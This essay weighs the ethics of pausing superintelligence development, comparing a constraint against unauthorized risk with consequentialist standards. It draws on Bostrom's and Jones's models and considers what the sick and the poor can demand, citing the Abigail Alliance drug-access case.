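Suppose that bombing a secret data centre has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills a quarter of humanity. The attack then exposes the average person to a 0.25% risk of dying in such a war. If it also removes a 5% risk of extinction, it removes twenty times as much risk as it adds, and a consequentialist would order it. McCarthy's right against risk might also permit it, because the good greatly outweighs the burden. But a strict constraint against endangering people without authorization would forbid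 it, just as it forbids the careful developer from joining the race, which would improve the odds by about as much.

Supporters of a pause can reply that developers who break it are responsible for the danger of stopping them. In some American states, a bank robber is guilty of murder if a police bullet meant for him kills a bystander. It is reasonable to blame the robber, but his guilt doesn't allow the police to fire into a crowd. People who live near the data centre, or in a country the war would reach, have done nothing to lose their protection. Anyone who thinks developers need authorization to risk these people's lives should want governments to obtain it too before using such force. An agreement that most countries had joined would come much closer to providing that authorization than an order from Washington or Beijing.

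A national ban avoids most of these dangers because a government can enforce it at home with courts, fines and inspectors. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which has not passed it. *Reason* magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine's main objection was its headline, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

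An American ban couldn't stop Chinese companies, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. To someone who wants to minimise the total risk, that delay may not be worth the loss of influence. But if the constraint is agent-relative, the United States already has a reason to pass a ban, because it would stop American companies from endangering everyone without requiring military force.

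## How a pause ranks under the constraint and under expected-value standards

An American ban that delayed superintelligence by six months could be a duty under one moral standard and a waste of lives under another. There are also more choices than a ban and a race. Developers and governments have at least five:

- They can build superintelligence and launch it as fast as possible.
- They can reach the capability as fast as possible, then hold the finished system back for some months, or a year or two, while they work on its safety.
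- One developer can pause alone.
- The leading developers can all stop under a coordinated conditional pause.
- Governments can ban superintelligence permanently.

The table ranks these options under the constraint and under three consequentialist standards. The person-affecting standard, which Bostrom uses, counts only people alive now. The prioritarian standard, in the version used here, also counts only people alive now but gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. The impersonal standard counts people alive now and everyone who might live in the future.

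The ranking depends on the facts, so the table covers a single case. Launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and nobody has authorized that risk. Safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and more than that for a while once researchers have the finished system. The coordinated pause lasts ten years. If the launch goes well, people live for another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's models.

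| Option | Constraint | Person-affecting | Prioritarian | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | Forbidden | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 3rd |
| Reach the capability, then delay briefly | Forbidden | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| One developer pauses alone | Required of that developer | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 3rd |
| Coordinated conditional pause | Permitted | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
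| Permanent ban | Permitted | 5th | 5th | 5th |

Pausing alone ranks equal to building fast because rivals would launch at about the same time anyway. The coordinated pause ranks lower under the prioritarian standard because waiting harms the sick and the poor most.

### Falling risk against continuing deaths

The calculation that made a 97% risk acceptable compared launching now with never launching. In his timing models, Bostrom adds the option of waiting. The risk falls as safety work continues, but people go on dying of ordinary causes. He gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch, which works out at 40 more years on average. If developers launch after t years, when the risk is x, a person can expect to live

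40 · (1 − e<sup>−t/40</sup>) + 1400 · e<sup>−t/40</sup> · (1 − x)

more years. The first part is life before the launch. The second is life after it, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it succeeds.

If the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, waiting one year makes the launch about two percentage points safer. The wait also gives each person a 2.5% chance of missing a launch that would have succeeded 80% of the time, a loss of about two points. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes eight months, so that is the best delay. From a starting risk of 50%, reaching that level takes 9.4 years.

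How low the risk should be before launch depends on how fast safety improves. If safety work removes half the risk each year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 3%. If it removes only 1% a year, people should launch at a risk of 69%, because most of them would die before the risk fell much further.

These are some representative results from Bostrom's tables, with and without a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year of life count for 3% less than the year before it:

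| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk of launching today | Best delay | Best delay with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | None | None |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 1% | 50% | None | 29 years |
| 1% | 95% | 31 years | 93 years |
| None | 50% | None | Never launch |
| None | 99% | Never launch | Never launch |

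(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31. A reader found the mistake by rerunning the model.)

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of a successful launch. Without discounting, a successful launch is worth 35 times as much as an ordinary remaining life. At 3% a year, it is worth only about 1.8 times as much, since most of the 1,400 years are so far away. If safety never improves, launching at that rate of discounting beats never launching only when the risk is below about 44%, so the answer for a 50% risk changes from launching at once to never launching.

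The longest delays amount to bans for people alive today, since few of them will live another 93 years. These delays appear in the model's results as delays rather than bans only because the model's death rate doesn't rise with age.

In Bostrom's model, better lives after launch shorten the best delay. With 3% discounting and a 20% starting risk, it falls from 2.6 years to nothing if life becomes twice as good. Adding caution lengthens it to 1.1 years when γ is 0.26, his middle value, but the risk at launch is still 17.9%. If the starting risk is 50% or more, developers in this version launch when it has fallen to about 21%, so a fairly cautious person who follows the model accepts a one in five chance that everyone dies.

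### What a year's delay costs in lives

A simpler calculation needs no assumption about 1,400-year lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.78% of eight billion. A year's delay saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points. This threshold is generous to developers because it assumes that AI would have prevented all of those deaths from the day it launched. If AI would have prevented half of them, the threshold falls to 0.39 points.

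If the risk starts at 20% and each year of waiting removes a tenth of what remains, the first year lowers it by two percentage points, well above the break-even figure. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 8%, which takes nine years.

Bostrom's model gives eight months for the same case. The difference arises mainly because he assumes a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is more than three times the real death rate. The average person has about 40 years left, but people mostly die towards the end of that time. The model therefore exaggerates how many people a short delay would kill.

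The choice of death rate changes the ranking. Launching at once gives people an expected 1,120 years of life. A ten-year pause gives them 1,023 at Bostrom's death rate, which is worse, but about 1,200 at the real death rate. This is why the coordinated pause ranks above building fast in the person-affecting column.

The sum also counts all deaths equally. If AI can't stop ageing, someone who dies during a delay is typically old and might have gained only a few more years, whereas extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths would then make waiting look even better.

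### Why the best delay comes late

Bostrom thinks safety would improve fastest just after developers reach the capability, rather than at a steady pace, because researchers could then study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

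If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, after which the risk is about 10.5%. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. These lengths follow directly from the assumptions, since each pause ends when progress is assumed to slow down. Nobody knows how quickly researchers would learn from a finished superintelligence, so the model's results depend mostly on a guess.

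If people could also choose how soon to reach the capability, they should often hurry. Suppose reaching it would normally take five years, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year in the meantime. The best plan is to skip those five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the case used for the ranking table, this plan gives people about 1,240 expected years at the real death rate, slightly more than the ten-year pause, so it ranks first under the person-affecting standard.

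Bostrom also models safety tests, where developers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause. This is the closest he comes to modelling a conditional pause, because test results determine when the delay ends, rather than a set date. Such a pause depends on developers being willing to act on a bad result.

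The plan has two practical weaknesses. First, it depends on a finished superintelligence being harmless until somebody decides to launch it. Christiano thinks the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft, and a thief would launch the system without waiting 1.3 years. Second, the leading developers are only a few months apart, so one of them could perhaps pause alone for 3.6 months, but a 1.3-year pause would probably require an agreement with its rivals. People who favour a late pause therefore have nearly as much reason to start negotiating now as people who favour an early one.

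A longer pause is easier to justify if fewer people die during it. Bostrom considers a world where medicine has already cut the yearly death rate to one in 1,400 before the launch. In the scenario above, with a 50% risk, the best pause then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He says better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer timelines optimal for people alive now. A pause that stopped work on superintelligence but allowed narrower medical AI to continue would lead to fewer deaths than a general halt, so it could be justified for longer.

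### Counting everyone who might live

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003) used the impersonal standard in *Astronomical Waste* and favoured safety over speed. He begins with an apparent argument for speed. Our galaxy belongs to a cluster of galaxies with about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and if each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

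But galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of that future. Extinction would lose all of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point also saves 1% on average. Bostrom concludes that this reduction in risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the calculation based on yearly deaths, which counts only people alive today, it is worth a delay of about fifteen months.

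Humanity could not safely wait ten million years, because something else would probably cause our extinction first. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war, carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would end them. In the 20% case, humanity's chance of survival is highest if developers wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. If the other dangers add up to 1% a year, the best delay is only about eight years. The impersonal standard can favour much longer pauses than the person-affecting one, but still only of years or decades.

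This also explains why a permanent ban comes last. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 63% chance of dying out within a thousand years. Bostrom also counts as an existential catastrophe anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, which a permanent ban might do even if everyone lived comfortably. Someone who thinks we could deal with other dangers and settle the stars without superintelligence would rank the ban much higher, perhaps first.

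In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves the impersonal standard for future work. This infuriates Häggström, who points out that humanity may not survive to do that work if somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence first.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

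Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). For Americans, it is worth about six times. As people get richer, additional goods add less to their lives and life becomes more valuable to them, so the ratio rises. Once it passes ten, they should switch the AI off.

When people should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones also calls this γ, though here it describes attitudes to consumption, not to years of life. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, they should never turn it on, because the limit is then five and Americans are already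 at six.

A second model has a single risk at the start, and asks how large it can be before people should refuse AI altogether:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth can't justify a 10% risk of extinction, but halving the death rate can. Halving it doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and an extra century doesn't lose its value the way extra goods do. Jones (2025) gives much the same limits in later slides, explaining that "we do not need a 4th flat screen TV". Developers who want to defend a 10% risk should therefore argue from medical benefits rather than economic growth.

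Jones counts future people as well, though he discounts their welfare. One of his results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he gives the future more weight and lets AI halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, because so many later generations would enjoy the longer lives. But his model assumes people must use AI now or never. If they can wait until it is safer, later generations get the longer lives anyway, and there is no need to risk their existence. Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk is lower may be best, and that his model leaves this out.

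Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds pauses to the model. Suppose an AI produces 30% growth with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases he tries, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it postpones the growth. It is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Houlden at first found that not pausing was often best. In August 2025 he discovered an error in his code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not.

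Another of Jones's papers, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), makes caution look more affordable. It assumes that somebody will develop AI. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. Some safety spending would fail, but in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of output on safety every year, even if future generations are given no weight. The average optimal share across his simulations is over 8%. No country spends anything like that on AI safety, so a person-affecting consequentialist who opposes a pause still has good reason to object to current spending.

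### What the constraint changes

In all of these models, a big enough benefit can make up for a higher risk. A constraint with a fixed limit doesn't allow this, because it rules out options before anyone compares benefits. If the limit is 1%, an unauthorized launch with a 20% risk is wrong whether success would bring 14 more years of life or 1,400.

The standards differ most when safety work doesn't reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and will stay there. Under Bostrom's model, launching immediately is best, since waiting only lets more people die. The constraint forbids launching until the people at risk authorize it, which could make the pause permanent.

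Under the constraint, the length of a pause depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk and whether the world authorizes taking it. With a 1% limit and a starting risk of 20%, a pause would last 28 years if safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and just over four years if it removed half. With the world's authorization, the pause could end immediately. Even then, the impersonal standard might favour waiting for decades, because people alive today can accept a risk to themselves, but their consent doesn't reduce the risk to their descendants.

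A constraint that grows stronger with the risk is less rigid. If AI really offered 1,400 years of life, someone who accepts such a constraint might allow a risk of several percent.

A late pause also fares worse under the constraint than under the person-affecting standard. Developers who race to the capability and then stop have already exposed people to the risk that the system escapes or is stolen. They could defend this only by showing that the risk was low enough or that they had permission before they built the system.

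A permanent ban and a conditional pause satisfy the constraint equally well, since neither exposes anyone to superintelligence without permission, so choosing between them requires some other reason. In the case behind the table, the pause ranks higher under all three consequentialist standards, because a ban gives up the benefits even after AI has become safe. Someone who applies the constraint first and then compares the outcomes of the permitted options will therefore favour the pause.

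### Choosing while unsure which standard is right

Many people who find something convincing in each of these standards don't always have to choose between them, because the standards mostly agree when the risk is very high or very low. At a 99% risk with no prospect of improvement, all of them favour never launching. Below about 1%, the consequentialist standards mostly favour launching, and so would a constraint with a 1% limit, though not Jonas's absolute ban. The estimates from people inside the AI companies fall between these extremes, where the standards can disagree.

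The standards can also all support waiting at first, then differ on whether to continue. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the calculation based on yearly deaths favours waiting for nine years. Supporters of the constraint and of the impersonal standard would accept that delay and ask for about twenty years more. In this case, a person who can't decide between the standards has almost a decade to think about it, or eight months on Bostrom's death rate. People would still disagree about whether the delay should come before or after reaching the capability.

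A person who is unsure which standard is right still has to choose. She could follow the one she finds most plausible, but then being 51% confident in it would mean ignoring the rest. She could instead multiply what is at stake under each standard by her confidence in it. With 10<sup>16</sup> future people, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 10<sup>14</sup> lives under the impersonal standard. Even if she is only 1% confident in that standard, it contributes 10<sup>12</sup> lives to the total, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. That standard would therefore determine nearly every choice, even if she thought it very unlikely to be right. An absolute constraint could dominate in the same way, because no finite number of lives can outweigh it.

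Bostrom mentions a method that avoids this, the "moral parliament". It is an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how much one believes it, and he describes the person-affecting standard as perhaps one caucus. The delegates bargain, so enormous stakes alone don't let one view decide the outcome. The parliament is more a metaphor than a procedure, and nobody can say exactly what the delegates would agree on, but it directs attention to what each side cares about most.

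Person-affecting delegates would care most about preventing a permanent ban, which would leave people with 40 more years of life instead of more than a thousand. They would lose much less from a delay of a few years. Impersonal delegates are willing to wait for a low risk, and delegates for the constraint want people to be asked. A coordinated conditional pause could give each group something it wants if it had fixed dates for reviewing the evidence, let medical AI continue, and ended with a decision by the people at risk.

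How long the pause lasted would depend on how many delegates each side had. The reader who adapted Bostrom's model to include concern for future generations got a wait of 11 years in the 20% case. The same reader also tried a larger sacrifice and found that people who would give up half of their expected years should wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table. Prioritarian delegates would be the hardest to win over, because the people they speak for are the least likely to survive the wait.

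## What the sick and the poor can demand

A man with pancreatic cancer has a 40% chance of surviving the coming year. His doctors can't cure him, but a superintelligence might. A ten-year pause would make most other people safer, but he would almost certainly die during it. If developers may not risk people's lives without their consent, he can reasonably ask why a government may take away his best chance of survival without his consent.

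On Bostrom's assumptions, a sick man who will probably die within a year appears to lose a great deal if the launch of advanced AI is delayed that long. He can expect 1,120 more years of life if it launches today with a 20% risk of extinction, but only about 460 if it launches a year later with an 18% risk. A healthy 20-year-old is almost certain to survive the year, so the same delay adds about 28 years to her expected life.

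### Why the worst off have more reason to hurry

Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch out of narrow self-interest. The old and the sick may not live to see a later one, and the poor and the miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Their actual choices may differ because they also care about other people. A grandmother might want developers to slow down for her grandson's sake, but her grandson might want them to hurry for hers, and Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

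A prioritarian standard shortens the best delay because the worse off have more reason to hurry. In the calculation based on yearly deaths, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay was nine years. If we count each death during the delay twice, because the people who die are mostly sick or poor, the best delay falls to less than two and a half years. If we count each three times, no delay is worthwhile.

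People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich ones, but they also have fewer years left to live, so their youth is not a reason to expect them to prefer a longer delay. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Bostrom notes that the difference in age makes the gap in remaining years much smaller but doesn't close it.

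The result also depends on how we decide whose life has gone badly. Bostrom considers four measures:

| What makes a person better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best delay |
|---|---|---|
| More years left to live | The old and the sick | Shorter |
| More years already lived | The young | Longer |
| A longer life in total | People who will die young | Shorter in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
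| Reaching about 70, with little value in later years | People who may not reach 70 | Much longer |

He rejects judging the strength of people's claims only by the years they have already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 of the same genetic disease, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years, when both can expect equally short lives.

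The last measure, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", would help supporters of a pause most. Roughly half of the people who die each year are over 70. If their deaths during a delay counted for almost nothing, the nine-year delay would lengthen to about fifteen years. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth little at 80 mainly because of pain, frailty and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

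This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that their claims are as strong as those of the young. An 80-year-old who treasures every month may still agree that a 20-year-old should get the last dose of a medicine, because the older person has already had the chance to do most of what people hope to do in life.

In the same study, the people who would have to decide for these patients underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. Disabled people have long complained of similar mistakes. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed people with serious disabilities and reported that just over half rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Many sick and disabled people may therefore have much more to lose from a failed launch than healthy people assume. They are still more likely to die during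 a long delay, so this weakens only part of Bostrom's argument.

### Barnett's price for a pause

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) opposes a pause without assuming 1,400-year lives. Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate human work, would clearly accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a decade's delay for one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. At the current death rate the figure is closer to 620 million, but that is still far more than the 80 million expected deaths from a one-point risk of extinction.

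These are both easy cases. In the harder case of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the first year of a pause prevents more deaths than it causes, so Barnett's own method supports it. He opposes a pause because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that waiting would hardly reduce the risk. Cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. This seems right for most of the harm AI does, but people can't learn from an accident that kills everyone.

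The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the charge more harshly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, if nobody had held it back, "a form of murder". By that standard, a drug regulator who asks for another year of trials commits murder whenever the drug turns out to work. Some patients do die waiting, as the regulator knows, but he is trying to prevent other deaths. Andreessen also leaves out the deaths that AI might cause.

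Fortune (2023) responded by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Few people are, but halting work on frontier models would probably delay some cures, even if nobody intended that. Supporters of a pause therefore need a better answer for the man with cancer than saying they don't oppose medicine.

### Being rescued, being blocked and putting others at risk

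The man could be demanding that other people rescue him, that they not stop anyone who is willing to help, or that they accept a risk of death so that he may live.

Most people think our duty to rescue others is weaker than our duty not to kill them. A biologist who gives up cancer research to play the piano may let people die, but she doesn't kill them. A company that voluntarily stops building frontier AI is in a similar position, but it has a much better excuse because it fears its work might kill the people it hopes to save.

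The demand that others accept a risk is much harder to defend. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined five hospital patients whom doctors could save by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who could not be moved. Foot thought the doctors must not make the gas, even though they could rightly give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one. The five have no claim to a treatment that kills someone else, even if they will die without it.

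Unlike the gas, superintelligence might not kill anyone, and it might benefit the people it endangers. Those differences could justify building it if the risk is low enough and the benefits reach each person, but they would justify it to healthy people as much as to sick ones. The man's illness gives him a reason to accept more risk himself, but not the right to decide what risks others face.

The demand not to be blocked is the most serious problem for a pause. A government that bans frontier AI sends inspectors to stop people who might find a cure. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant argues that delaying a cure doesn't harm patients, since nobody can sue a scientist for retiring a year before discovering one. An opponent of a pause answers that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies, because it would force developers to stop, whereas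 the scientist chose to.

In 1993 the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who later signed the statement against Anthropic, illustrated the difference between killing and letting die with the example of a man who jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. If an enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves her own net to catch two other people, she only lets him die. A government that bans AI looks more like the enemy, because it removes help that someone else was providing.

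One could reply that no net exists yet, since nobody has built a superintelligence or knows whether it could cure this man. That makes the ban less like killing, but someone who locked the fire engines in their station would still be seriously to blame. A better comparison is Foot's 1984 case, in which rescuers are driving to save five people from the incoming tide and a trapped man blocks the only road. They must not run him over. A police officer who stops their jeep uses force to prevent a rescue, but doesn't wrong the five or need their consent, because they were never entitled to be rescued by running someone over.

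Whether a pause wrongs the sick therefore depends on whether developers would wrong everyone else by continuing. If the risk of extinction were one in a billion, banning AI would be like stopping an ambulance because it might hit someone. At 10%, it would be much more like stopping the jeep. But this defence of a pause covers only dangerous AI. Software that reads mammograms doesn't threaten humanity, and a ban that included it would wrong the patients it could have helped.

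### Risking your own life to save it

In 2001 a 21-year-old American student, Abigail Burroughs, died of cancer after failing to get experimental drugs that her doctors thought might help. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let companies sell some drugs to terminally ill patients after the first phase of testing. That phase usually involves only 20 to 80 people, and the whole process takes nearly seven years on average, according to the Alliance. It argued that people with no other treatment face a "different risk-benefit tradeoff", and that a delay that is sensible for others may be fatal for them.

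The FDA doubted that the proposal would help patients, and the Alliance sued. It won before three judges in 2006, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in August 2007. Griffith (2007), writing for the majority in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*, found no constitutional right to drugs that companies have not proved safe and effective. SCOTUSblog reported that the court split eight to two and that the dissenters thought the case was about "a right to save one's life".

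The Alliance had compared its members to people who break the law in self-defence or out of necessity, and to victims whose rescuers are obstructed. According to the case summary *Abigail Alliance v. FDA*, the court rejected all three comparisons. It said that Congress had already ruled out necessity by restricting experimental drugs, and that self-defence concerns the use of force, whereas these patients wanted to take a risk. It also said that the rule against obstructing rescuers doesn't override scientific reasons for testing a drug first.

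These patients lost even though they wanted to risk only their own lives. A patient who demanded superintelligence would be risking other people's lives too, and so would have a far weaker case in court. The moral question is more open, and many people think the dissenters were right. In 2018 Congress gave terminally ill patients a legal way to get drugs without the FDA's permission once the drugs have passed the first phase of testing. The law removes a barrier for these patients but doesn't entitle them to the drugs, because companies can still refuse to supply them.

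A right to try a drug that might kill the neighbours would be much harder to defend. Pig organs raised this problem in the 1990s. Someone with a failing heart might accept one from a pig, but a pig virus could adapt to humans inside his body and start an epidemic. In 1998 the transplant researcher Fritz Bach and several colleagues proposed a moratorium until the public had debated the danger, because the patient could consent only for himself. American regulators chose strict monitoring instead. Surgeons have since given genetically modified pig hearts and kidneys to a few people, and no epidemic has followed. The request for a public debate was still reasonable, since nobody in 1998 could be sure there would be no epidemic.

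Patients' groups also disagreed about experimental drugs. The National Organization for Rare Disorders, which represents people whose diseases often have no treatment, supported the FDA against the Alliance, as did the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Earlier access would expose patients to more drugs that are useless or toxic, and could make it harder to recruit volunteers for the trials that show which drugs work. People who speak for the sick therefore can't assume that the sick always want new treatments sooner.

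The judges also thought the "democratic branches are better suited" than courts to balance the uncertain risks and benefits of medical technology. That reasoning would support an elected government that imposed a pause and, equally, one that looked at the evidence and let developers continue, although a single government can't accept the risk for people in other countries.

### The right to benefit from science

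Patients can also appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which says that everyone has the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights made a similar right binding on the countries that ratify it. China has ratified the covenant, but the United States has only signed it.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would be hard to reconcile with this right if AI could be made safe. A temporary pause is easier to defend. The Covenant allows governments to limit its rights by law to promote the general welfare, and preventing extinction surely qualifies. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the Covenant endorsed the precautionary principle for technologies that might cause unacceptable harm. It also said that precaution shouldn't hinder beneficial science, and it recommended transparency and public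 participation in controversial cases.

The right is also mainly about sharing. A woman who dies of tuberculosis because she can't afford drugs that have existed for decades has a much clearer complaint under it than someone whose disease has no cure. If governments took the right seriously, they would first owe the poor medicine that already exists.

### Comparing one person's claim with another's

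Contractualists don't let many small benefits outweigh one person's serious loss, which could help the man with cancer. The research group Rethink Priorities applied contractualism to charity in *If contractualism, then AMF* (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets). In one example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove the danger either for Amy or for all 200. Protecting the 200 would prevent two expected deaths and protecting Amy only half of one, but Rethink Priorities thinks a contractualist should probably save Amy, since nobody else's claim is nearly as strong as hers.

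On the most optimistic assumptions about AI, the man with cancer is in a position like Amy's. If developers launch now and can cure him at once, he has an 80% chance of living. If they wait a year, he has a 33% chance (40% of 82%). The delay lowers his chance of living by 47 percentage points and raises each healthy person's by about two. If Amy's claim wins, his seems to win too, even though there are billions of healthy people.

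But Amy and the 200 others all want help with dangers that you didn't create, whereas a healthy person who objects to a launch is asking developers not to expose her to a 20% risk of death. Many contractualists would give her complaint more weight than a request for rescue, and it is serious enough that the number of people who share it might matter. Rethink Priorities allows that numbers can matter, since it thinks a contractualist could save 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of dying instead of one person with a 50% chance.

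The man's claim also depends on AI curing him in time. Barnett points out that medical progress needs more than ideas. More research money in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depend on other industries, such as liquid helium production. Even a superintelligence might need months or years to test a cancer drug and build factories for it. If there is only a one in twenty chance that a cure would reach the man before he dies, a year's delay lowers his chance of survival by a little over two percentage points, about as much as it raises each healthy person's. People whose diseases will kill them in five or ten years have a better case, since there is more time for a cure to reach them.

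Rethink Priorities asked whether donors should buy bednets or try to prevent human extinction. It favours bednets because they make a large difference to particular people who are very likely to benefit, while most work on extinction makes a tiny difference to each person's chances. It concedes that AI could be an exception if the risk to people now alive is high enough and we can reduce it enough. It doubts that most people should believe this, partly because it expects such work to lower the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points. A pause that lowered the risk by two percentage points would do 200 times as much.

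Anyone who wants to hurry AI for the sake of the poor should also find the bednets embarrassing. A child who may die of malaria this year has a very strong claim to a net that costs a few dollars. If her parents asked why people so worried about her future were building a superintelligence instead of providing the net, it would be hard to answer well.

### Whether the gains would reach the poor

If superintelligence kills everyone, a farmer in Malawi dies along with the shareholders in San Francisco. If it succeeds, he may or may not receive the treatments. Bostrom leaves the question of who gets the benefits outside his paper, but it is easy to add to his simplest model. Let s be the chance that a person receives the longer life when the launch succeeds, and suppose that otherwise she lives the 40 years she would have had anyway. The gamble then lengthens her expected life if

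(1 − x) · (1400s + 40(1 − s)) > 40.

The table gives the highest risk of extinction she should accept if she cares only about life expectancy:

| Chance of receiving the treatment | If it gives 1,400 years | If it gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

If AI can stop ageing, even a 1% chance of sharing in the benefits makes a 10% risk of extinction worthwhile on this measure. If it adds only 20 years of life, a 10% risk is a bad bet for anyone whose chance of treatment is below about 22%. The model also assumes that people who get nothing are no worse off than before. But AI could take their jobs, or leave them with governments that no longer need their work or taxes.

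Andreessen expects technology to bring "material abundance for everyone". He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. The spread of cheap mobile phones through Africa supports his optimism, and copying a good medical chatbot costs even less than making a phone. But most of the other 98% can go to people who are already fairly rich. In 1996 doctors found that a combination of drugs could keep people with HIV alive. The treatment cost more than $10,000 a year, and most of the people who needed it lived in Africa. Few of them received it until cheap generic versions and foreign aid arrived years later, and millions died in the meantime.

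People in many poorer countries seem more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025, 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. But these surveys cover products that people can already use, and in poorer countries they mostly reach people in cities with internet access, so they don't measure whether an Indonesian farmer would accept a 10% risk of extinction.

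African governments have mainly asked for a larger share of AI. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, dozens of them backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. A pause on frontier models would leave most of that plan intact, because the plan depends largely on computers, skills and data that rich countries already have.

### What a pause would owe them

When a government quarantines a healthy traveller to protect other people, it should at least feed her. She has done nothing wrong, and everyone else benefits from her confinement. The sick are in a similar position during a pause. Even if the pause doesn't violate their rights, they lose more from it than anyone else, so the people it protects should do something for them.

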